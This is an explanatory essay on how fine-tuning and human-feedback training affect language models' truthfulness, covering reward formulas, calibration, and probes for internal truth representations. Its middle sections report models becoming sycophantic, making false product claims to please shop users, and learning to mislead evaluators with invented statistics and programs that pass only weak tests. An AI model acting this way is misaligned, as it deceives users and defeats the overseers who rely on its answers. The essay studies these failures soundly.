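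The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions was usually best after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and it fell as the model learned the rest. A larger share of unknown examples also means fewer known ones, so the researchers repeated the runs with the unknown examples removed. Removing them made almost no difference to accuracy if training stopped at the best point. After 50 epochs, the models trained with unknown examples did worse, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples, so these examples did harm only once the model had learned them.

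A simple linear formula fits the results well. Let $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ be the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, out of $|D|$ in the set. Accuracy on new questions, in percent, is then roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|},$$

and the formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 points. In the half-and-half run, accuracy did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The match is partly luck, since the model had already learned a few unknown examples at the earlier point.

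The damage is easier to see when all the training examples come from one group. These are the percentages of new questions that the model answered correctly after 50 epochs:

| Trained only on | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Maybe known | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Weakly known | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
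| Unknown | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

A model that memorised only facts it hadn't known before then missed nearly half of the questions it used to get right every time. At the best point to stop training, before it had memorised the new facts, it still answered 95.6 percent of those questions correctly. So memorising new facts isn't harmless, although Goldberg had supposed it was. His readers' first objection was partly right, because fine-tuning can add a fact, but it can also make the model get others wrong.

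The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues held back seven relations from training, and found that training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at questions such as who founded an organisation. The estimated harm per unknown example was a little over a third of that within the trained relations. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers unsupported by its existing knowledge, as Schulman had predicted.

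Their method also shows that a trainer can find out what a model knows, although sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million answers from the model. Leaving out the unknown examples then removed most of the damage. According to the paper, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models tried to match their training examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Why the model loses facts it had

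Schulman's explanation is that the model learns to answer regardless of what it has stored. Another possibility is that new facts overwrite old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this by training a small model, with about 44 million parameters, on invented biographies giving each person's birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and location. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate how well a model would predict these details if it knew only how common each one was.

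As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it did worse than this baseline on people outside the corpus, because it gave wrong details about them with too much confidence. That is a worse fault than the guessing that Kalai and colleagues' theorem requires, since a calibrated model would spread its probability over the possible dates. But on average the model was still less confident about these people than about those it had been trained on, so its output partly reflected the missing information.

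When Zucchet and colleagues went on to train the model on biographies of new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on a selection of the old people did not cause this collapse. The researchers trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to facts. The patterns in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention layers reproduced the main effects.

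This is hard to explain by behaviour alone. The new biographies had the same form as the old ones, and the model had always filled in every detail, so it could not have learned a habit of answering from the new text.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models and compared the explanations. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 percent in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question-and-answer format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall and ended at about 96 percent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 or 12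 points below the accuracy they reached without unknown facts. All three models are small by current standards and don't reason step by step before answering.

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, whereas training on a million identifiers lowered it by no more than about 4. If the harm came simply from practice at answering unknown questions, or from the model running out of capacity, the two sets should have done similar damage, because both contained the same number of new facts and the model learned all of them.

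With 10,000 places of each kind, forgetting rose steadily with how closely the base model's hidden states for the invented names resembled those for real cities:

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 |

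The proposed mechanism is interference in a shared memory. Treat each stored fact as a link between a key $k_x$, the vector that represents the subject $x$, and a direction $u_y$ in the model's output that favours the answer $y$. A training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle ,$$

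where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A single step does little, but many steps can push Greece past Italy.

The theory predicts that the chance of losing an old fact rises with $\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}\,/\,m_h$. Here $S_h$ is the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old fact's subject, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led before training. This fits the finding that the model lost more of the facts it had known less firmly. Compared with before training, its score fell about 21 points on maybe-known facts and 13 on highly known ones.

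But the formula fails if we use the similarities from the table. A million identifiers would then have an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places would have one of at most 10,000, yet the name-like places did more damage. The overlap that matters must be something other than raw similarity, perhaps what remains after removing features that all the names share. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and the experiments support interference better than they support this formula.

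They are also weaker evidence against Schulman than they may appear. A model can easily tell an identifier from a place name, so it might learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it treats cities. More importantly, the model could already answer the held-out questions, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions it could not answer. Interference can explain why a model forgets that Milan is in Italy even if Schulman is right about what it does when asked for a title it never learned.

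### How far the remedy works

If interference does the damage, a trainer might prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy of it as a teacher. They then train on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{distill}} .$$

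The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities over possible next tokens have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can still learn the answer for Bergadena, but the second term penalizes unnecessary shifts in probability between plausible countries.

With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, to 91 percent, compared with 78 percent under standard fine-tuning. The model still learned 93 percent of the unknown facts, compared with 95 percent under standard fine-tuning. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the predictions left accuracy between 78 and 84 percent. If the trainer does not want to add facts, updating only the attention layers also works. Held-out accuracy then stayed at 93 percent, and the model learned 1 percent of the unknown facts.

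The evidence from more realistic training data is weaker. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, first raised held-out factual accuracy from 82 to 87 percent and then lowered it to 79.5. Self-distillation ended at 85 percent and attention-only training at 86. The effect is in the same direction as in the main experiment, but the test had only 229 questions, so the gap between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation is about 13 answers. Self-distillation also protects only knowledge from pretraining, so it doesn't help with a question whose answer is in neither the pretraining corpus nor the fine-tuning set.

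### What a model does when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model cannot easily connect an unfamiliar question with its true answer, but can still reduce its training loss by learning one good blind guess for all unfamiliar questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples, so the model should fall back on this mix whenever it is asked another unfamiliar question.

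The researchers tested the idea mainly on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. In one experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The researchers trained one copy on unfamiliar questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on unfamiliar questions whose right answers were always B or C. Both copies favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C. Both copies had been trained only on correct answers, but they had learned which letters to guess when a question was unfamiliar.

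Another experiment, on short trivia questions, is the closest thing here to a direct test of premise 2. One copy of the model learned the true answer to every training question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A second copy learned true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones, and it abstained more often instead as test questions became less familiar. A third copy learned the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random. It abstained at about the same rate whether or not the question was familiar.

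The number of refusals did not matter by itself. The second copy learned when to abstain because its refusals coincided with a difference it could detect, and it applied what it learned to questions outside the training set. That difference was between familiar and unfamiliar questions, not between true and false answers. Premise 2 predicts this result. The result also confirms both halves of Schulman's argument, since the same true answers and the same refusals can teach different things depending on what knowledge the model already has.

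Gekhman and colleagues obtained a similar result when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7 percent of new questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. It was therefore right on about 36 percent of all questions and wrong on 22 percent, while the model trained on true answers throughout was right on 43 percent and wrong on 57. The refusals removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about 7 right answers per hundred questions. After 50 epochs, 61.8 percent of the answers given were still right, so the late decline had largely gone.

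Kang and colleagues found that rewards can also shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored zero, it increasingly abstained. A random guess among four options earns $0.25\times 2-0.75\times 3=-1.75$ points on average, which is better than $-3$ but worse than zero. Models trained to judge answers tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct.

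### Adding correct answers or choosing among them

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on true answers about some topics and found that it also became more truthful on topics it had not been trained on. This is the strongest evidence that true answers teach something broader. Memorising cannot explain the result, because a true answer about nutrition contains no information about the law.

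Writers who are accurate about one subject are often accurate about others, and their texts share features, such as an encyclopedic style. Joshi and colleagues suggest that, because identifying the type of writer helps a model predict text, the model may form a representation of a truthful type, which they call a truthful persona. Fine-tuning on true answers would then push the model towards this persona on every topic. As evidence, they report that a probe could predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written any of it. In a further experiment with invented arithmetic, truthfulness carried over to new cases only when the training text came from sources that were consistently accurate or consistently inaccurate.

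If this is right, supervised fine-tuning can use a difference between true and false answers beyond familiarity, and premise 3 is doubtful. But the model may have simply learned to contradict the question. The questions came largely from TruthfulQA, a collection about popular misconceptions, where true answers often deny something the question suggests, so contradicting the question could make a model look more truthful on many topics. The probe and the arithmetic experiment make this less likely to be the full explanation, but neither shows how much of the gain on real questions came from a persona.

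Even a real persona would help only with answers that the model has in some form. The corpus contains both the myth that people use a tenth of their brains and its correction, and moving towards accurate writers favours the correction. The same shift could make answers about Kalai's birthday worse, because an accurate writer asked for the date would usually give it, and a model that imitates such a writer without having the date will give a false one in an authoritative tone.

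The results for the four groups of questions also suggest that the gains come from selecting answers the model already has. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on highly known facts answered 60.1 percent of new maybe-known questions correctly at the best stopping point. Training on maybe-known facts instead raised this to 69.9 percent. The training examples contained none of the answers to those test questions, so the model must have become better at producing answers it already had. On unknown questions, no training set brought accuracy above 3.2 percent. Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave similar advice in 2023, in a remark the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He called fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" than putting the information in the prompt.

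Selecting which facts to train on can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Kaplan and colleagues trained their smallest model only on highly known facts, its accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent, even though nothing in the training data was false or new to the model. They suggest that training on easy facts strengthens a way of retrieving answers that misses the harder ones. If so, the model may still store some of the answers it no longer gives.

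## What human feedback rewards

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to write a correct answer, while human feedback training only needs somebody to say which of several answers is better, so developers can use it on questions that nobody has answered for them. Relying on people's preferences makes premise 4, that the signals used in fine-tuning do not measure truth, much more plausible, because people can prefer an answer for many reasons besides its truth.

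### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yields a set of pairs in which one answer beat another. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these numbers into the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$:

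$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The difference in reward is therefore the log odds of the preference. Equal rewards mean judges are split evenly, and a difference of 1 means 73 percent prefer the higher-reward answer. Developers fit $r$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

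The next stage trains the language model $\pi$ to write answers with a high reward, without moving too far from the model $\pi_0$ that it started as. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger pressure towards high rewards. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse what this training does:

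$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)} .$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training only approximates this.

None of these formulas includes a term for truth, so an answer's truth can affect its reward only by changing which answers the judges choose. Suppose a judge compares a true birthday with an equally fluent false one, notices the error with probability $c$, and otherwise picks at random. The judge then chooses the true date with probability $(1+c)/2$, and its reward is higher by $\log\frac{1+c}{1-c}$. The difference is 2.94 if judges catch 90 percent of false dates and 0.62 if they catch 30 percent. If they catch none, both dates get the same reward.

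### A made-up date against "I don't know"

Suppose that raters give one point to an answer they approve of and nothing to any other. They approve of every true date, catch a false but fluent date 30 percent of the time, and mark down every "I don't know". The expected rewards are:

| Response | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| True date | 1 |
| False date | 0.7 |
| Date picked at random | 0.701 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

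A model that has no information about Kalai's birthday can only guess or abstain, and the training strongly favours guessing.

Comparisons give the same result. If raters prefer the false date to "I don't know" except when they catch the error, they choose the date 70 percent of the time, and its reward is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Suppose a model initially gives a date half of the time and abstains the other half. After training with $\beta=1$, it gives a date 70 percent of the time. With $\beta=5$, it does so nearly 99 percent of the time, so training can make the model favor the date much more consistently than the raters did.

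To change this, raters would have to catch most errors and also give some credit for "I don't know". If they catch a fraction $c$ of false dates, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $1-c(1-p)$ on average. If raters catch every false date but give "I don't know" nothing, this becomes the usual right-or-wrong grading, which also favours guessing. If they give "I don't know" half a point but catch only 30 percent of false dates, guessing always does better, because it scores at least 0.7 on average. If they give it half a point and catch 90 percent, abstaining scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below 44 percent.

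### Gains where the judges could check

Early results of human feedback training were nonetheless good. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its outputs on closed-domain tasks such as summarising, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. A judge can notice an invented detail by comparing the output with the text supplied, so $c$ should be fairly high. The comparison is with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so the improvement includes whatever the supervised stage contributed.

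InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, though the size of the gain is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues say in their summary that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their detailed results, however, they call the improvements small but significant, and their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In 2023, OpenAI also reported a gain on TruthfulQA for GPT-4. Many judges know that a popular myth is false, so their preferences can favour the correction, much as supervised training on true answers does.

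The training does not seem to have removed the ability to abstain. When the prompt said to answer "I have no comment" if uncertain, the InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies instead of confident falsehoods, and they did this better than GPT-3.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. This makes the gains in truthfulness more impressive, but they are also likely to be largest where a false answer is visibly unhelpful.

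### Lost calibration and agreement with users' errors

The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests one way reinforcement learning could have made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, and the first is right 60 percent of the time on questions like this. If the reward model scores the first answer higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the trained model gives it 92 percent, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time. The trained model still gives the more likely answer the higher probability, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is. It is unknown whether this happened to GPT-4.

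Human feedback can reduce correctness more directly by rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might find agreement more supportive, or might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

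They prove how such a preference grows during training. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. In the ideal solution, the probability of agreeing changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0} .$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time will agree 33 percent of the time after training, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time will agree 2 percent of the time. The training therefore does the most harm, at least in absolute terms, on questions that the model already answered inconsistently.

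To test how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user write "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer more likely to repeat the user's error on prompts where rewards favoured agreement, and less likely to repeat it on the others.

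These results count against the strict version of premise 4. On most prompts the reward favoured the correction, so the preferences contained information about truth. But a model trained on the rewards also learns from the prompts where the reward did not favour the correction, and a version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the supervised version it came from.

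Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$ when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and zero otherwise. They have not tested it in training. The penalty applies only to prompts whose implied belief is false, so removing the bias in human preferences this way requires another source of information about which beliefs are false.

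### Pleasing the customer

Sycophancy requires a user who already believes something false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied users who merely hoped for good news. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. In their virtual shop, a user asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features. For the cheapest of three products, the researchers varied the table so that the product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after human feedback training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. These are the percentages of cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature:

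| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No entry | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

When there was no entry, the model left the matter open 62 percent of the time before training and 10 percent after. This drop would be expected if the reward favoured definite good news over an honest "I don't know". Across the three conditions, which had equal numbers of cases, the model's claims matched its information in about 71 percent of cases before training and 44 percent after.

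The researchers also asked the model about the features in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They define a Bullshit Index as

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1-|r_{pb}(p,y)| ,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement, $y$ is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells them that it is false, and $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs, or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. Human feedback training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it.

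A weakness of the index is that a model that says yes to nearly everything will score close to 1 whatever it believes. But saying yes regardless of belief is also a fair description of what went wrong here. If the beliefs did survive the training, this experiment is evidence for premise 4 and against a simple form of premise 3, since the model had a state that separated the true claim from the false one and the reward trained it to answer without using that state. But the information was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models have such a state for facts they must recall from memory.

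The shop is also an extreme case, because the most pleasing answer there is so often false. The four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked increased by 27 to 58 percent in the shop, but by about 4 to 10 percent on two broader sets of prompts about advice and politics.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether the training makes errors harder for people to catch. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The evaluators could read the passage and run the programs.

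Each question-answering model learned from one of two reward models. The first imitated human judgements on the same task, and the second imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

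| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs judged right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. People caught only about 30 percent of the wrong answers from models trained with the general reward. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test evaluators wrote. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs than on the original model's, so carelessness does not explain the result.

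Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only the right option or a program that passed all the tests. These models were correct more often, and people's tendency to approve of wrong outputs increased much less than it did with human feedback. This suggests that the human feedback reward caused the larger increase.

But the experiment gave the models little chance to become more accurate, although they could still become more persuasive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they scored each answer and its argument without the text needed to check them. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages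 did not contain enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges do not have time to check long documents. That is a reasonable description of a judge checking an obscure birthday, but not of a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document and can supply the document. The runs that rewarded correctness probably used the same shortened passages. If so, the missing text can't be the whole reason accuracy failed to rise in the main experiment.

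The human results still show that people with the passage in front of them approved of most of the trained models' wrong answers, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary human feedback training produces such models. The programming results have a similar but smaller flaw, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

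### Better judges

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these failures come from poor judges, and that experts, more time or help from AI systems would make the feedback more accurate. The best recent evidence for this comes from the same re-examination. Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on having the passages.

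This is a substantial point against premise 4. The reward model had learned from general human preferences, not from labels of true and false, yet once it could read the passage, its rewards made the language model more accurate. But the test covered only one of the original settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers would have fooled people. The test also improved the information available to the reward model rather than the skill of human raters. The language model always had to choose one of two options, so the test doesn't show whether better-informed feedback teaches a model to abstain.

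When no supplied document contains the relevant facts, people have to look them up to judge answers better, which is expensive. Experts could check only a small fraction of the questions people ask, and the reward model would have to extend their judgements to the rest. Researchers tested how well reward models do this, using models built from LLaMA, a 2023 Meta model, mainly in its 30-billion-parameter version. They trained the models to pick the better of two responses to ordinary instructions, such as Titan or Europa when the instruction was to name Saturn's largest moon. They then tested the models on 69 changes of task, measuring how many examples a model got right as a share of those it could get right if trained directly on the new task.

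The reward models generalized well across many large changes, such as from easy problems to hard ones and from English to Spanish, averaging 85 percent on changes of this sort. But on tests designed to separate good answers from answers that merely resemble internet text, they averaged 53 percent, about the same as guessing. Models trained on generic instructions, such as writing a healthy grocery list, did poorly on TruthfulQA. Overall, they would have done better by choosing whichever response was more probable as internet text.

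So difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure. In most of the training examples, the true answer was presumably also the more plausible one, so a reward model that learned to prefer plausible text would have fitted them just as well as one that learned to prefer true text. It would then fail when a false answer is more plausible than the true one, as when a hallucination or a popular myth needs correcting. Training on such examples might help, but somebody has to find and label them. These reward models are old and small, and newer ones may generalise better.

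AI systems could make answers easier to check. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including models that criticise an answer, write tests for a program or debate each other in front of a judge. They note that most of this work had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here. AI judges also make mistakes of their own, as the poor agreement between automated and human hallucination labels shows.

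Human labels aren't a reliable standard for some kinds of misleading answer either. Liang and colleagues asked 1,500 participants across two studies to identify empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and similar faults. Agreement between participants was only slightly better than chance, ranging from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding more raters of the same kind would average out some of this noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias they share.

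Another approach takes the reward from the model's own hidden states. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) built reward models from probes for truth and used them to fine-tune Vicuna, a small open chatbot. Accuracy improved on the yes-or-no questions he targeted, and performance on general language tasks did not get worse. Such a reward doesn't depend on what a rater notices, although some of the probes still needed labelled examples. It works only if the hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones, and it can't correct a myth that the model represents as true.

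## Whether models represent truth internally

Macijauskas's reward depends on models having an internal state that separates facts from plausible falsehoods, contrary to premise 3. Researchers have been looking for such a state since at least 2022, and their results seem to contradict one another. They disagree partly about what would count as such a state.

### What would count as representing truth

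The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the most developed answer in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag in producing its text. They set four requirements, which a model's internal state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that readings of the model's internal state are mostly right on questions we expect the model to be able to answer. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and the same approach makes sense for a model. Coherence means that the readings fit together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite readings, rewording a sentence should not change its reading, and the method should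 also work on compound sentences. Uniformity means that the same method works for cities, numbers and every other subject.

A model uses an internal state if it relies on that state when it produces text. Researchers test this by altering the state and checking how the output changes. The test is simple for grammar, because changing a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular should make it predict "is" instead of "are". Truth is harder to test, since the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

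These are requirements for a belief, but an internal state could refute premise 3 without meeting all of them. A state that was accurate, coherent and uniform would refute it even if the model didn't use that state, because fine-tuning could exploit a difference that doesn't yet affect the model's answers. Uniformity matters most here because the objection's conclusion is about correctness in general.

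A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth in any dataset that researchers can label. Researchers have to choose well-settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such facts are usually also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. Statements of these facts are often likelier text too, since a corpus will mention Paris as the capital of France far more often than as the capital of Japan. The internal state that the probe reads might instead mark the voice of a reliable source, as the persona hypothesis suggests. A probe that read any of these properties would seem to detect truth until researchers tested it on sentences where the property doesn't match truth. A true sentence that hardly anybody would write, such as "Paris is not the capital of Japan", could test for likelihood,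 and a popular myth could test for common belief.

Testing for coherence doesn't rule out all of these alternatives either. People who believe a statement mostly disbelieve its negation, so a probe for "most Westerners believe this" would pass many of the same logical tests as a probe for truth.

### The claim that models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers doubt that language models represent truth internally. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that the models lack any intent regarding the truth of their output (reported in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*). In its strongest form, the argument is that a model trained only to predict text would not learn to keep track of truth. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan made a similar point about knowledge when he wrote of a bare language model that "all it does, at a fundamental level,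 is sequence prediction".

Herrmann and Levinstein say that the argument wrongly infers how a system works from what its training rewarded, although they are replying to Shanahan and the linguist Emily Bender rather than to Hicks and his co-authors. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for holding true beliefs, yet we track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, as Sutskever and Chalmers also suggested. Herrmann and Levinstein develop the point in an earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, and treat whether models actually do this as a largely empirical question.

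The reply does not refute the whole indifference thesis, because a model might represent the truth and still write without regard to it, as the assistant in the virtual shop apparently did after human feedback training. The training objective is a much better reason to expect this indifference than to expect that nothing inside the model tracks truth.

### How a probe reads a hidden state

A model has a hidden state of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token, because it can draw on the whole sentence. A linear probe multiplies each number in this vector $h$ by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

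$$s(h)=\theta\cdot h+b .$$

A high score $s(h)$ for a hidden state $h$ means "true". The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers call a truth direction. They often find it by logistic regression, which minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-y\,s(h)})$ over labelled statements, where $y$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones.

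Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high when a sentence names things that usually go together, such as Paris and France. The second is 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. Without knowing what the numbers represent, we train a probe on simple affirmative sentences, using the subtraction method. The hidden states average $(4,1)$ for the true sentences and $(0,0)$ for the false ones, so $\theta=(4,1)$. With the boundary halfway between the averages, the score is $4h_1+h_2-8.5$.

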